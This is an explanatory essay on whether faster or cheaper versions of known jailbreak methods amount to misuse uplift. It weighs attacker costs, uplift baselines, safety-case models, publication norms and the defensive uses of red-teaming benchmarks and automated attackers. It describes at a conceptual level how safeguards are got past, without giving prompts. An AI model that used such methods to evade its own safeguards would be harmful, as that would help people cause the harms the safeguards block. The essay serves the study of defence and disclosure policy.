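# Should efficiency improvements to known jailbreak methods be treated as misuse uplift?

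## What a jailbreak costs and what misuse uplift means

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or manipulating an AI model so that it gives help that its safeguards are meant to block. Much published jailbreak research makes a known attack faster, cheaper or easier to run rather than introducing a new kind. People disagree about whether releasing such work helps those who want to misuse AI or mainly helps those who test and defend models. The disagreement depends on how much time, money and effort an attack takes and how much more harm an attacker can do with it than without it, two quantities that are easy to confuse.

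### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops harmful use of a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes the safeguards a careful developer might use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen each request and answer. The developer also checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and retrains its models on the jailbreaks it learns of. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI deploys a model with "High" dangerous capabilities only once it judges that, taking its safeguards into account, it has sufficiently minimized the risks.

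The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts designed to get past safeguards and produce harmful content. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes between a hazard (a category of harm, such as violent crime), an attack (the mechanism that induces the harmful behaviour) and a risk (the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity). In those terms, a more efficient attack doesn't change the hazard, and any damage it does would come mostly from making the harmful outcome more likely.

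Jailbreaks differ in reach. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, distinguishes minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block out of caution. A narrow one unlocks a single harmful behaviour. A universal one is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary. Clymer and colleagues require it to turn any question into an input that gets the same answer as a model without safeguards would give. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, require only a success rate above 75% in at least one domain.

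The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had examined by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But universal jailbreaks are getting harder to find on some models. Timm and colleagues found none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

### What the attacker pays

Benchmarks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak works. As *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) points out, this rate does not measure what the attack costs. The search cost is the resources needed to find a working jailbreak the first time. The per-use cost is the resources needed to apply it to one more request. The attacker also needs some skill, risks detection or a ban, and may get worse answers than an ordinary user would.

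An invented example shows how the first two interact. Suppose that finding a jailbreak costs $1,000 and that each use costs $0.10. For an attacker with 50 requests the total is

$1,000 + 50 × $0.10 = $1,005.

Making the search ten times cheaper cuts the total to $105, while making each use ten times cheaper cuts it only to $1,000.50, a saving of $4.50. A paper could truthfully report either as a tenfold improvement. The per-use improvement doesn't save as much as the search improvement until 10,000 requests, when each saves $900.

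If the attacker in the example copies a jailbreak that someone else has published, they pay nothing for search and only $5 for use, and cheaper use removes nearly all of that. If instead the developer repairs the flaw after every ten uses, the attacker has to search five times and pays $5,005, of which cheaper search would save $4,500. Fast repair therefore raises the value of any method that finds the next jailbreak quickly, even though it ought to favour the defender.

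In practice, the money and time needed to find a jailbreak vary widely between models. Timm and colleagues put the price of finding one universal jailbreak at about $58 on one leading model and $278 on another. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness on one, while the other took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

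Those hours are for experts, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. In a draft scheme for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic separates expertise in the field of the attack, such as hacking, from expertise in handling language models. It also separates the difficulty of obtaining a jailbreak from the difficulty of turning it into a working attack. A release can make one of these trivial without changing the others.

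Clymer and colleagues propose a test that counts bans as time. Members of a red team (people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses) keep their accounts, but each act that would have triggered a ban adds to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. This treats a ban as a delay, which seems right for a suspended account and less right for a report to the police.

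Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Jailbreak Tax* that jailbreaks could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%. The loss is smaller in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured an average loss of 33.1% in Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% in its much stronger Opus 4.6. In the invented example, an attacker who finds half the answers useless can send 100 requests instead of 50 and pay $1,010. This works only if the attacker can tell which answers are good, and a novice often can't.

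### Uplift as a difference

Misuse uplift is the ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model or a release, beyond a baseline of what they could already do by other means. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, with conventional tools as the baseline. An uplift study measures this gain directly by giving one group an AI model and another group existing tools such as internet search. In one such comparison, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet.

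Clymer and colleagues express uplift as the expected yearly harm with the assistant on the market minus the expected yearly harm without it. Their model also offers a way to estimate the effect of a more efficient jailbreak. It starts with a curve that gives a novice's chance of success after a given time with an assistant that has no safeguards. Safeguards shift the curve to the right, because the novice needs extra time to get each request past them. The model then combines the shifted curve with an estimate of how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying.

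In an example with invented numbers, a novice using an assistant without safeguards needs three weeks to collect the help required for a given chance of success. Getting past safeguards adds five weeks, for a total of eight. A faster version of a known jailbreak cuts those five weeks to one, so the novice reaches the same chance of success after four weeks. This matters only for people who would persist for four weeks but not for eight. The faster jailbreak adds a lot of risk if there are many such people, but none if everyone either gives up in the first week or never gives up. At most, a jailbreak can cut the time spent evading safeguards to zero, which leaves the attacker with the assistant as it would be without safeguards.

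Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Still, it shows that the same time saving can add more or less harm, depending on attackers' limits.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a research group releases a quicker way to find a known jailbreak, and the cost of a search on some well-defended model falls from $1,000 to $100. If the baseline is the older method, the release gives uplift, because a person with $100 to spend can now get harmful help that they could not afford before. Now suppose the baseline also includes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and that this model answers the same questions equally well. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusal training from such models, and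 the developer cannot repair copies that other people hold. Against this baseline, the release gives no uplift, because the attacker could have used the open-weight model instead.

The second baseline applies only to questions that an open-weight model can answer. In late 2025, the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones, so the release would still matter for the newest capabilities.

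Anthropic reasoned this way about its own model in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had a stake in that result, because the US government had placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the bypass. But a comparison with less capable models is the right kind of evidence for a claim of little uplift.

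Baselines also change over time. Anthropic's draft severity scheme includes a hypothetical jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a real and serious software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, an attacker would have gained a lot from this jailbreak. Today every scanner detects it, so the same discovery by the model would give an attacker no gain.

Industry documents describe uplift in similar terms but leave its size vague. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the critical threshold as help that "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" a low-skilled attacker needs. A more efficient jailbreak could meet that description because it saves resources or time. However, the companies devised these thresholds to decide when a model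 needs more safeguards, so applying them to a research release extends them beyond their original purpose. The Forum also concedes that "significant" uplift has no agreed definition, and that how to weigh help spread across many novices against help that lets a single actor mount a large attack is an open question. More efficient jailbreaks will often provide the first kind of help.

Companies use different baselines to measure uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts a fixed historical baseline with a marginal one, which changes with what is already available. In mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats, quoted in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares the help a novice gets from a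 model with the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Microsoft instead used a baseline of currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that even other frontier models would not allow, and Amazon compared its models with other publicly available research and tools. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also reserved the option to reconsider their safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

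The Forum notes that a fixed baseline does not account for real changes in what attackers can do and may handicap a careful developer. A marginal baseline allows "risk creep", in which many small increases, each acceptable by itself, add up to a large one. The same can happen with papers. If a search costs $1,000 and ten successive papers each make it 20% cheaper, it ends up costing about $107. No single paper saves an attacker more than $200, and a reviewer who compared each paper only with the previous one would find little to object to.

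### What gets released

The form in which a jailbreak method is released determines which parts of an attack become easier. A paper that describes a faster method shortens the search for working prompts for readers who have the skill to rebuild it. Releasing the code removes much of the rebuilding, though the user still has to get it running, point it at a target and pay for the computing. A packaged tool that runs many attacks replaces skill as well as time, because its makers have already chosen and combined them. A set of working prompts removes the search entirely, so the attacker only has to use them.

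Prompts probably also stop working first. Timm and colleagues adapted public attacks for their tests instead of copying them, because they expected developers to patch exact prompts once those circulate widely, while the underlying method would still work in new prompts. If they are right, a list of prompts helps an attacker a great deal but only for a short time, while a paper is less help at first but stays useful for longer. Open-weight models are an exception, because nobody can patch the copies already in circulation, so old prompts keep working on them.

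### Cheaper attacks and new attacks

An efficiency improvement is a change that reduces the money, computation, time, queries or skill a known attack needs, without adding a new kind of attack. Timm and colleagues provide a fairly pure example. They tested 1,000 random combinations of known attack components and 500 combinations assembled by experts. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the experts' combinations proved universal. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. Yet the two sets succeeded and failed in much the same places, so Timm and colleagues concluded that the experts were exploiting the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones.

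Novelty is a poor guide to uplift. A new kind of attack that costs more than existing ones may be of no use to attackers, at least until developers fix the older flaws. And a large enough saving on a known attack can have the same effect as a new one. Suppose a known method needs $10 million of computing for each target, and a refinement cuts that to $1,000. This is an efficiency improvement, but it lets a single person use an attack that only states and large companies could afford before. A cut from $50 to $5 would probably give few new people access.

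There are three main views on how to classify releases of this kind. One is that they are misuse uplift, because every reduction in the cost or skill required lets people get harmful help who would otherwise have given up. Another is that they are mainly tools for defenders, who must run far more attacks than most attackers do and so benefit most from greater efficiency. The third is that each release's severity should be graded by how far it takes an attacker beyond the baseline and how easily the attacker can use it.

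## The case for counting cheaper attacks as uplift

Safeguards rarely make misuse impossible, so most of the protection they give comes from making it slow, expensive or risky. A release that removes some of that cost also removes some of the protection. Written out in full, the argument for calling this misuse uplift has five premises:

1. Safeguards protect people by making misuse costly, because no safeguard is unbreakable.
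2. Some would-be attackers can't or won't pay the present cost.
3. The release lowers the cost far enough for some of these people to pay it.
4. They would not soon have had the same saving without the release.
5. What defenders gain from the release does not outweigh the harm that the extra attackers do.

Premises 1 to 4 are enough to show that some people gain an ability to cause harm. Premise 5 is needed to show that the release does harm on balance, so someone could accept the other four and still publish.

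The UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had examined by late 2025, which is good evidence for Premise 1. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the institute's Xander Davies attributed the progress in robustness to developers' effort and investment rather than to models getting smarter. That fits the premise, since the developers' work had made attacks more laborious. The premise may be weakening for the best-defended models, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for two of them. If known methods stop working on a model altogether, making them more efficient won't help anyone attack it.

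### A simple model

The other premises fit into a small calculation. Let *n* be the number of would-be attackers each year who can afford the new price but could not afford the old one. Let *p* be the chance that one of them succeeds and *H* the harm that a success does. Then

uplift = *n* × *p* × *H*.

Suppose a release cuts the price of a working jailbreak from $1,000 to $100, and 30 people a year have budgets between those figures. If each has a 1% chance of success, and a success does $10 million of damage, the uplift is 30 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $3 million a year in expected damage. These numbers are invented, and the same calculation works if attackers are limited by hours instead of money.

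Most of the dispute is about *n*, which is zero if nobody's budget lies between the two prices. The model can't show whether any real attackers have budgets in that range, which is an empirical question.

Premise 4 puts a time limit on the harm. If the same saving would have reached attackers three months later anyway, the release is responsible for only a quarter of a year's uplift, or $750,000. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* points out that defenders, researchers and other attackers may each discover the same jailbreak independently, and the same is presumably true of ways to make one cheaper.

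For premise 5, suppose that 50 people a year could already afford an attack before the release, and that the release adds 30, for a total of 80. If the release also leads the developer to make repairs, those repairs have to stop 30 of the 80, or 37.5%, to bring the number back to 50. If only five people could afford the attack before, the total after the release is 35, and the repairs have to stop 30 of them, about 86%. So the fewer people who could afford an attack before, the more complete the repairs have to be to justify making it cheaper.

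The model omits two effects that work in opposite directions. People unwilling to pay $1,000 may also be less skilled, which would lower *p* for the newcomers. But attackers who could already pay that much now get more attempts for their money.

### From red-team hours to risk

Clymer and colleagues developed this reasoning much more fully in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. In it, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, keeps the risk of some large-scale harm below a threshold *T*. The threat is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

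That budget already weakens one reading of premise 2. Timm and colleagues could find a universal jailbreak on two leading models for less than $300, which a person with several thousand dollars could easily afford. A release therefore matters to this attacker mainly if it saves time or reduces the skill needed.

The safety case starts with a measurement of how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to answer these requests despite the safeguards, and the developer pays them for succeeding. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each red teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they have had fulfilled after a given time spent on evasion. The developer adds time for the bans the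 red teamers would have incurred, then combines and extends the curves to get *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

An uplift model turns that time into risk. Experts estimate *a*, the number of attempts a year, and *D*, the damage from a successful one. If *p*(*t*) is a novice's chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the probability distribution of how long novices keep going, the yearly risk is

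*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the average chance of success across novices who give up at different times. Uplift is how much the safeguarded assistant raises *R*.

The delay that safeguards cause enters through the success curve:

*p*<sub>safeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unsafeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

Here *Q* is the number of useful requests a novice makes per day, so *r*/*Q* is the time that *r* requests take without safeguards. An efficiency improvement reduces *E*(*r*).

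An invented example shows how sensitive the result can be. Suppose that novices make 100 attempts a year, lasting 48 days on average, and that each day adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. Novices spend three days evading safeguards for every day of useful help, so they progress a quarter as fast as they would without the safeguards. A release then cuts the evasion time from three days to one.

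| Situation | Added chance of success per day | Successes per year | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 0.02% | 0.96 | none |
| Safeguarded assistant, before the release | 0.025% | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Safeguarded assistant, after the release | 0.05% | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.1% | 4.8 | 3.84 |

The release cuts evasion time by two-thirds and multiplies the uplift by six. The increase is so large because the safeguards had limited novices using the assistant to barely more than they could do without it. If the developer's threshold was one extra success a year, the release moved the assistant from well under it to over it.

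### When the release comes after deployment

Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after launch. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's short account of the same work, agrees and also predicts that more people will try to get past them. The developer in the safety case therefore keeps the red team working throughout deployment. The team may search the internet and black markets for new methods, as an attacker would, so a published shortcut should soon show up in its curves. The developer retrains its models every 24 hours on jailbreaks that come to light. If risk is forecast to exceed *T*, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

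The paper simulates the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, to check whether a month is quick enough. The risk rises gradually because novices who are partway through an attempt still have work to do. In the example run, it takes three months to pass *T*, which leaves the developer time to act. A more efficient version of a known jailbreak can at most make evasion effortless, and the simulation already covers that. So if the simulation's assumptions hold, releasing that version raises the risk for a while but doesn't overturn the safety case.

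Some of those assumptions are doubtful for this kind of release. The simulation holds the number and timing of attempts fixed when the jailbreak appears, but premises 2 and 3 imply that a cheaper jailbreak brings in people who would not otherwise have tried. Suppose the release in the invented example also doubles the attempts to 200. Successes would rise to 4.8 a year, as many as the original 100 attempts would have produced with no safeguards. The three-month margin would also shrink, by an amount that depends on how fast the newcomers arrive.

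Daily retraining is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who can find the next jailbreak quickly. Clymer and colleagues let their red team look for replacements, so a continuous evaluation would show if they became faster to find. The developer would still need a remedy other than patching jailbreaks one at a time.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is an arbitrary figure. It suits harms that take a novice months to bring about. They say it would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. The uplift argument is strongest for these fast harms, where a few answered requests are enough and the damage may be done before any repair. It is also stronger for a steady stream of releases than for a single one, because a developer that faced a serious new shortcut every month would always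 be in its grace period.

### Does openness favour the defender?

Computer security researchers have a standard reply to premise 5. When they find a flaw in a program, they usually warn its maker and then publish, because they think defenders gain more from the knowledge than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking whether it applied to their field.

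In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first released only part of it, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics responded with arguments familiar from software. University of Washington researchers published the code for Grover, a model they had built to generate fake news, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

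Shevlane and Dafoe list the conditions on which such arguments depend. Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another anyway. It also helps them less if they don't read research, can't understand it, or need a lot of other resources to apply it. Some defensive knowledge helps attackers too. For example, the design of a detector can show them how to avoid detection.

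Defenders likewise gain only from information that is new to them and that they can use. Their gain also depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. These conditions are better for software than for locks. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

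Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the locks, because it exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Their example was a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They also suspected that the defenders, often large technology companies, were the most likely to discover the relevant insight on their own and so gained least from reading about it. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, but they did not weigh the other benefits of open science.

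Two parts of Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis bear directly on efficiency improvements. The first is the "Goldilocks zone", their term for the people whom publication helps most, who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to make it. Releasing code extends this zone to less capable people who could not have rebuilt the method from a paper. The second is their response to two common excuses for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds only a little to what is known. They set both aside and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

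This advice applies premise 4 to a policy instead of a single release, which makes the premise easier to defend. If a rival paper is due next month, releasing one paper now adds at most a month's worth of harm. The rival paper matters much less when a conference is choosing a rule, because the rule would hold back that paper too.

Part of Shevlane and Dafoe's case does not apply to jailbreaks. The weakness is in a service that the developer usually runs and can change for every user at once, rather than in a social habit. By Shevlane and Dafoe's own criteria, that favours publication, and daily retraining of the kind Clymer and colleagues describe would be faster than most software patches. However, the UK AI Security Institute's record suggests that patching a jailbreak doesn't secure a model in the way that patching a program removes its flaw. Open-weight models are more like the locks,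 but their safeguards are already so easy to remove that a new method saves attackers little.

The wider question of who gains from security knowledge is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities may also help attackers find and exploit them, and lists how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

Shevlane and Dafoe observe that warning defenders about a problem is redundant when they already know of it, which probably counts more against efficiency improvements than against other attack research. A new kind of jailbreak can reveal a vulnerability that the developer had missed, but a more efficient version of a known one usually can't. Defenders may still learn that the vulnerability is more urgent than they had thought, and they can test for it more efficiently. The case against premise 5 has to rest mostly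 on benefits like these.

### Whether the argument proves too much

The most serious objection is that accepting these premises would mean condemning nearly all security research. Any published attack saves somebody some effort. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. Zhang defines an attack paper as one that mainly identifies, demonstrates, improves or evaluates a way of exploiting a weakness. If we condemn every paper that saves attackers effort, we have to condemn most of those 644, along with the defence papers that reveal how to evade a detector. Zhang thinks the field rewards attacks too much, but still calls both kinds of research essential and doesn't ask for fewer attack papers.

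Part of the objection fails because premise 5 limits the argument to cases where repair is slow or partial, or where defenders learn little. Where a patch is quick and complete, defenders often gain more than attackers, and the argument then gives no reason to hold the research back.

Uplift is also a matter of degree. A paper that lets one more person a year attempt a minor fraud and a paper that lets a thousand people attempt something lethal both give uplift, but they don't have to be treated alike. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* distinguishes information that merely documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Its developers published their methods and pooled results, withheld the attack prompts and code, and kept the full evidence available to authorised auditors. A test of degree can therefore let research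 continue while holding back the parts that would help an attacker most.

This reply saves the argument but weakens its conclusion. Someone has to decide how large a reduction is material, and when Anthropic published its draft severity scheme, it noted that no agreed framework exists for describing how severe a jailbreak is. No one has good figures for *n*, *p* or *H* either. If most efficiency improvements give a little uplift and a few give a lot, a researcher can't decide what to do from the label "uplift" alone.

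Proponents of this view can fall back on placing the burden of proof on those who release a more efficient attack, who would have to show that it saves attackers little or that defenders gain more. The best argument for this is that publication can't be undone, while a researcher who withholds a tool can still release it later. The makers of the MLCommons benchmark likewise treated each disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. But waiting leaves defenders without a tool they could have used.

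## The case for counting them as tools for defenders

The opposing view is that efficiency improvements help defenders more than attackers, because defenders run many more attacks and save on each one. An attacker can stop after one success, but a defender has to try many attacks on every version of every model, for every kind of harm. Attackers also already know the method, so a more efficient version doesn't let them do anything new. More efficient attacks also let people outside the large AI companies check those companies' claims about their safeguards.

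### What a cheaper version adds

The claim that a more efficient version of an attack adds no ability is most convincing when the attack already takes little effort, because the attacker has little left to save. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated versions of published attacks on three Anthropic models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Most attempts failed. Those that worked usually did so within one or two rounds of refinement, with an open-weight model doing the attacking and no human expert involved.

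The claim is weaker for expensive attacks, because a large enough saving gives new people access to them. Supporters of publication can concede this and still base their argument on the difference in volume.

### How many runs each side needs

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, provides a realistic count for the tester. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports results for 11 known attacks, 264 harmful requests and eight open-weight models. If every attack is tried with every request on every model, that makes

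11 × 264 × 8 = 23,232 runs.

Under attack, the models gave unsafe answers 18.65% of the time. If every try has the same independent chance of success, an attacker with one request and one model would need about 1/0.1865 ≈ 5.4 tries on average. Suppose a run costs $0.10 and a release cuts that to $0.01.

| | Tester | Attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs needed | 23,232 | about 5.4 |
| Cost before the release | $2,323 | $0.54 |
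| Cost after the release | $232 | $0.05 |
| Saving | $2,091 | $0.48 |

The tester saves more than 4,000 times as much as the attacker, and saves it again whenever a developer updates a model.

Testers can't easily skip those updates, because safeguards sometimes get weaker. Franco ran 15,652 attacks against each model and got confirmed harmful answers in 5.76% of cases from Opus 4.8, 2.72% from Fable 5 and 8.19% from the newer Fable 5.1. Some of the increase between the two Fable models may be due to the attacking model, which Franco changed between rounds. Old attacks can also still work after an update. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

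Defenders also need to test many kinds of harm and more than one version of each attack. In Franco's test of Fable 5.1, one attack succeeded on 7.63% of all requests but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation, one of the 55 kinds of harm tested. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that an attack's most successful setting failed on some requests where other settings succeeded. A developer who fixes only the reported version may leave the model vulnerable to the others.

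One weakness of the table is that it compares one tester with one attacker. About 4,300 attackers making one request each would together save as much as the tester. That hardly matters in this example, because nobody gives up an attack over 48 cents. It matters much more if the release lowers the cost of finding a working jailbreak. If the cost of a search falls from $1,000 to $100, a tester who searches once on each of eight models saves $7,200. Eight attackers who search once each save the same amount in total, not counting any new attackers who can now afford to search.

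Defenders' need to run many attacks is a good argument for releasing methods that make each run take fewer resources, but a much weaker one for methods that reduce the resources needed for the first successful jailbreak. Many improvements probably do both.

A faster jailbreak also leaves some of a tester's work unchanged. MLCommons chose its 264 requests by screening about 12,000 candidates on 12 models without any jailbreak, which required roughly 144,000 answers. Franco had five AI models judge each of 6,840 apparent successes. Making the attack ten times more efficient will therefore make the whole evaluation less than ten times more efficient.

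### Testing from outside the companies

Cost limits what outsiders test. Franco planned one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 but abandoned it because of the expense. This is only one case, but it is direct evidence that a cheaper attack would have produced a measurement that nobody at the institute made.

Several organisations now publish comparisons across developers. Timm and colleagues tested four models under identical conditions, and FAR.AI summarised the tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of 56 models that partly measures whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results for 54 models on attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. These comparisons can show a customer or regulator what a developer's own tests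 would not, such as whether a rival's safeguards are stronger.

Gray Swan also relies on human volunteers, and has paid them more than $1 million in prizes since 2024. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and about a quarter of the participants broke at least one. Some of the others may not have tried hard. A tool that let the rest succeed would increase the supply of testers, but it would also let unskilled attackers succeed.

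Outside researchers face contractual obstacles as well as the price of testing, and a cheaper attack does not help a researcher whose contract prohibits the test. MLCommons left closed models out of its benchmark partly because the providers' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, recommends that providers protect responsible researchers and pay for reports of flaws. It also proposes a centre to pass reports on to everyone affected.

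### Strong attacks and useful attacks

Developers also use attacks to train their models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that OpenAI trained to attack its own models, mainly through prompt injection, which places instructions meant to hijack a model in text it reads while working. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in a simulated exercise that was not part of the training.

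This is good evidence that large numbers of automated attacks can strengthen a model, but weaker evidence that developers need outsiders to publish faster ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, an amount few outside groups could match. Published improvements probably matter more to small developers and independent testers.

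Defenders need varied attacks as well as a large number of them. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model trained on a small set of attacks quickly learns those patterns and stays vulnerable to others. When they trained their attacker against a single model, it often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so they trained it against many models at once.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, measured directly how much each attack helps a defender. Their method, called A-MESS, starts with a score *v*(*S*) between 0 and 1 for how safe a model is after a defender has used a set of attacks *S* to protect it. The value of attack *i* is then

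φ<sub>*i*</sub> = average of [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)],

where the average runs over every order in which the defender could add the attacks, and *P* is the set already added when *i*'s turn comes. This average is known as the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among members of a team.

An attack that breaks models well may be worth little to a defender. Suppose attack A raises the score by 0.6. Attack B is a faster version of A that exposes the same weaknesses, so it also raises the score by 0.6 alone but adds nothing once the defender has A. Attack C exposes a different weakness and always adds 0.2. The Shapley values are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. But a developer who already trains on A gains nothing from B's examples and 0.2 from C's, even if C rarely breaks an unprotected model.

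Efficiency improvements will often resemble B, like the expert attacks in Timm and colleagues' tests, which exploited the same weak points as random ones.

To test whether the most successful attacks are also the most useful for defence, Zhou and colleagues ranked ten categories of attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. They ranked the categories once by success against the unprotected model and once by the model's safety score after they had added examples from each category to its prompt, a defence that needs no retraining. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (Spearman 0.215, Kendall 0.190). The most successful category broke the model 62% of the time but ranked seventh for defence, while a category that never succeeded ranked second.

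The scores differ less than the ranks suggest. The seventh-placed category scored 0.846, compared with 0.904 for the best. With only ten categories, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The test also used examples in a prompt, so it may not predict what happens when a developer retrains a model. Zhou and colleagues did retrain another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but to check whether they could predict the scores of untested combinations of attacks. After measuring 150 combinations, they could predict them fairly accurately.

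A third experiment tested which attacks a defender should pick if they can use only a few. It used Ministral-3-8B, again with examples in the prompt, and a score weighted 80% on resisting jailbreaks and 20% on not refusing harmless requests.

| Attacks chosen | Score with two attacks | Score with four attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice (average of five) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Most successful against the unprotected model | 0.572 | 0.861 |
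| Chosen by A-MESS | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Without any defence, the score was 0.196. Choosing the two most successful attacks was slightly worse than choosing at random, but choosing the four most successful was much better. That set of four differed from the A-MESS choice by one attack. Success rates are therefore somewhat useful to a defender, but not enough to choose a small set well.

Zhou and colleagues compared kinds of attack rather than faster and slower versions of the same one, so they did not measure the value of a speed-up. Their reasoning suggests, though, that a faster attack helps a defender mainly by freeing money and computing for something else. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes a trade-off for a red team with fixed computing. The team can find jailbreaks for more requests by relying on a few highly effective strategies, but it then loses variety, which may be what safety training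 needs most. A speed-up eases that constraint only if the team spends the savings on different attacks. If it runs the same attack ten times as often, it only measures a known weakness more precisely.

### A benchmark with private attacks

The MLCommons benchmark is a purely defensive use of known attacks. MLCommons takes them from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and invents none of its own. It gives a model each harmful request plainly, then repeats it with a jailbreak. The difference in the share of safe answers is the "resilience gap". Across all eight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. For requests about violent crime they rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so a test with only plain requests would have missed most of these unsafe answers.

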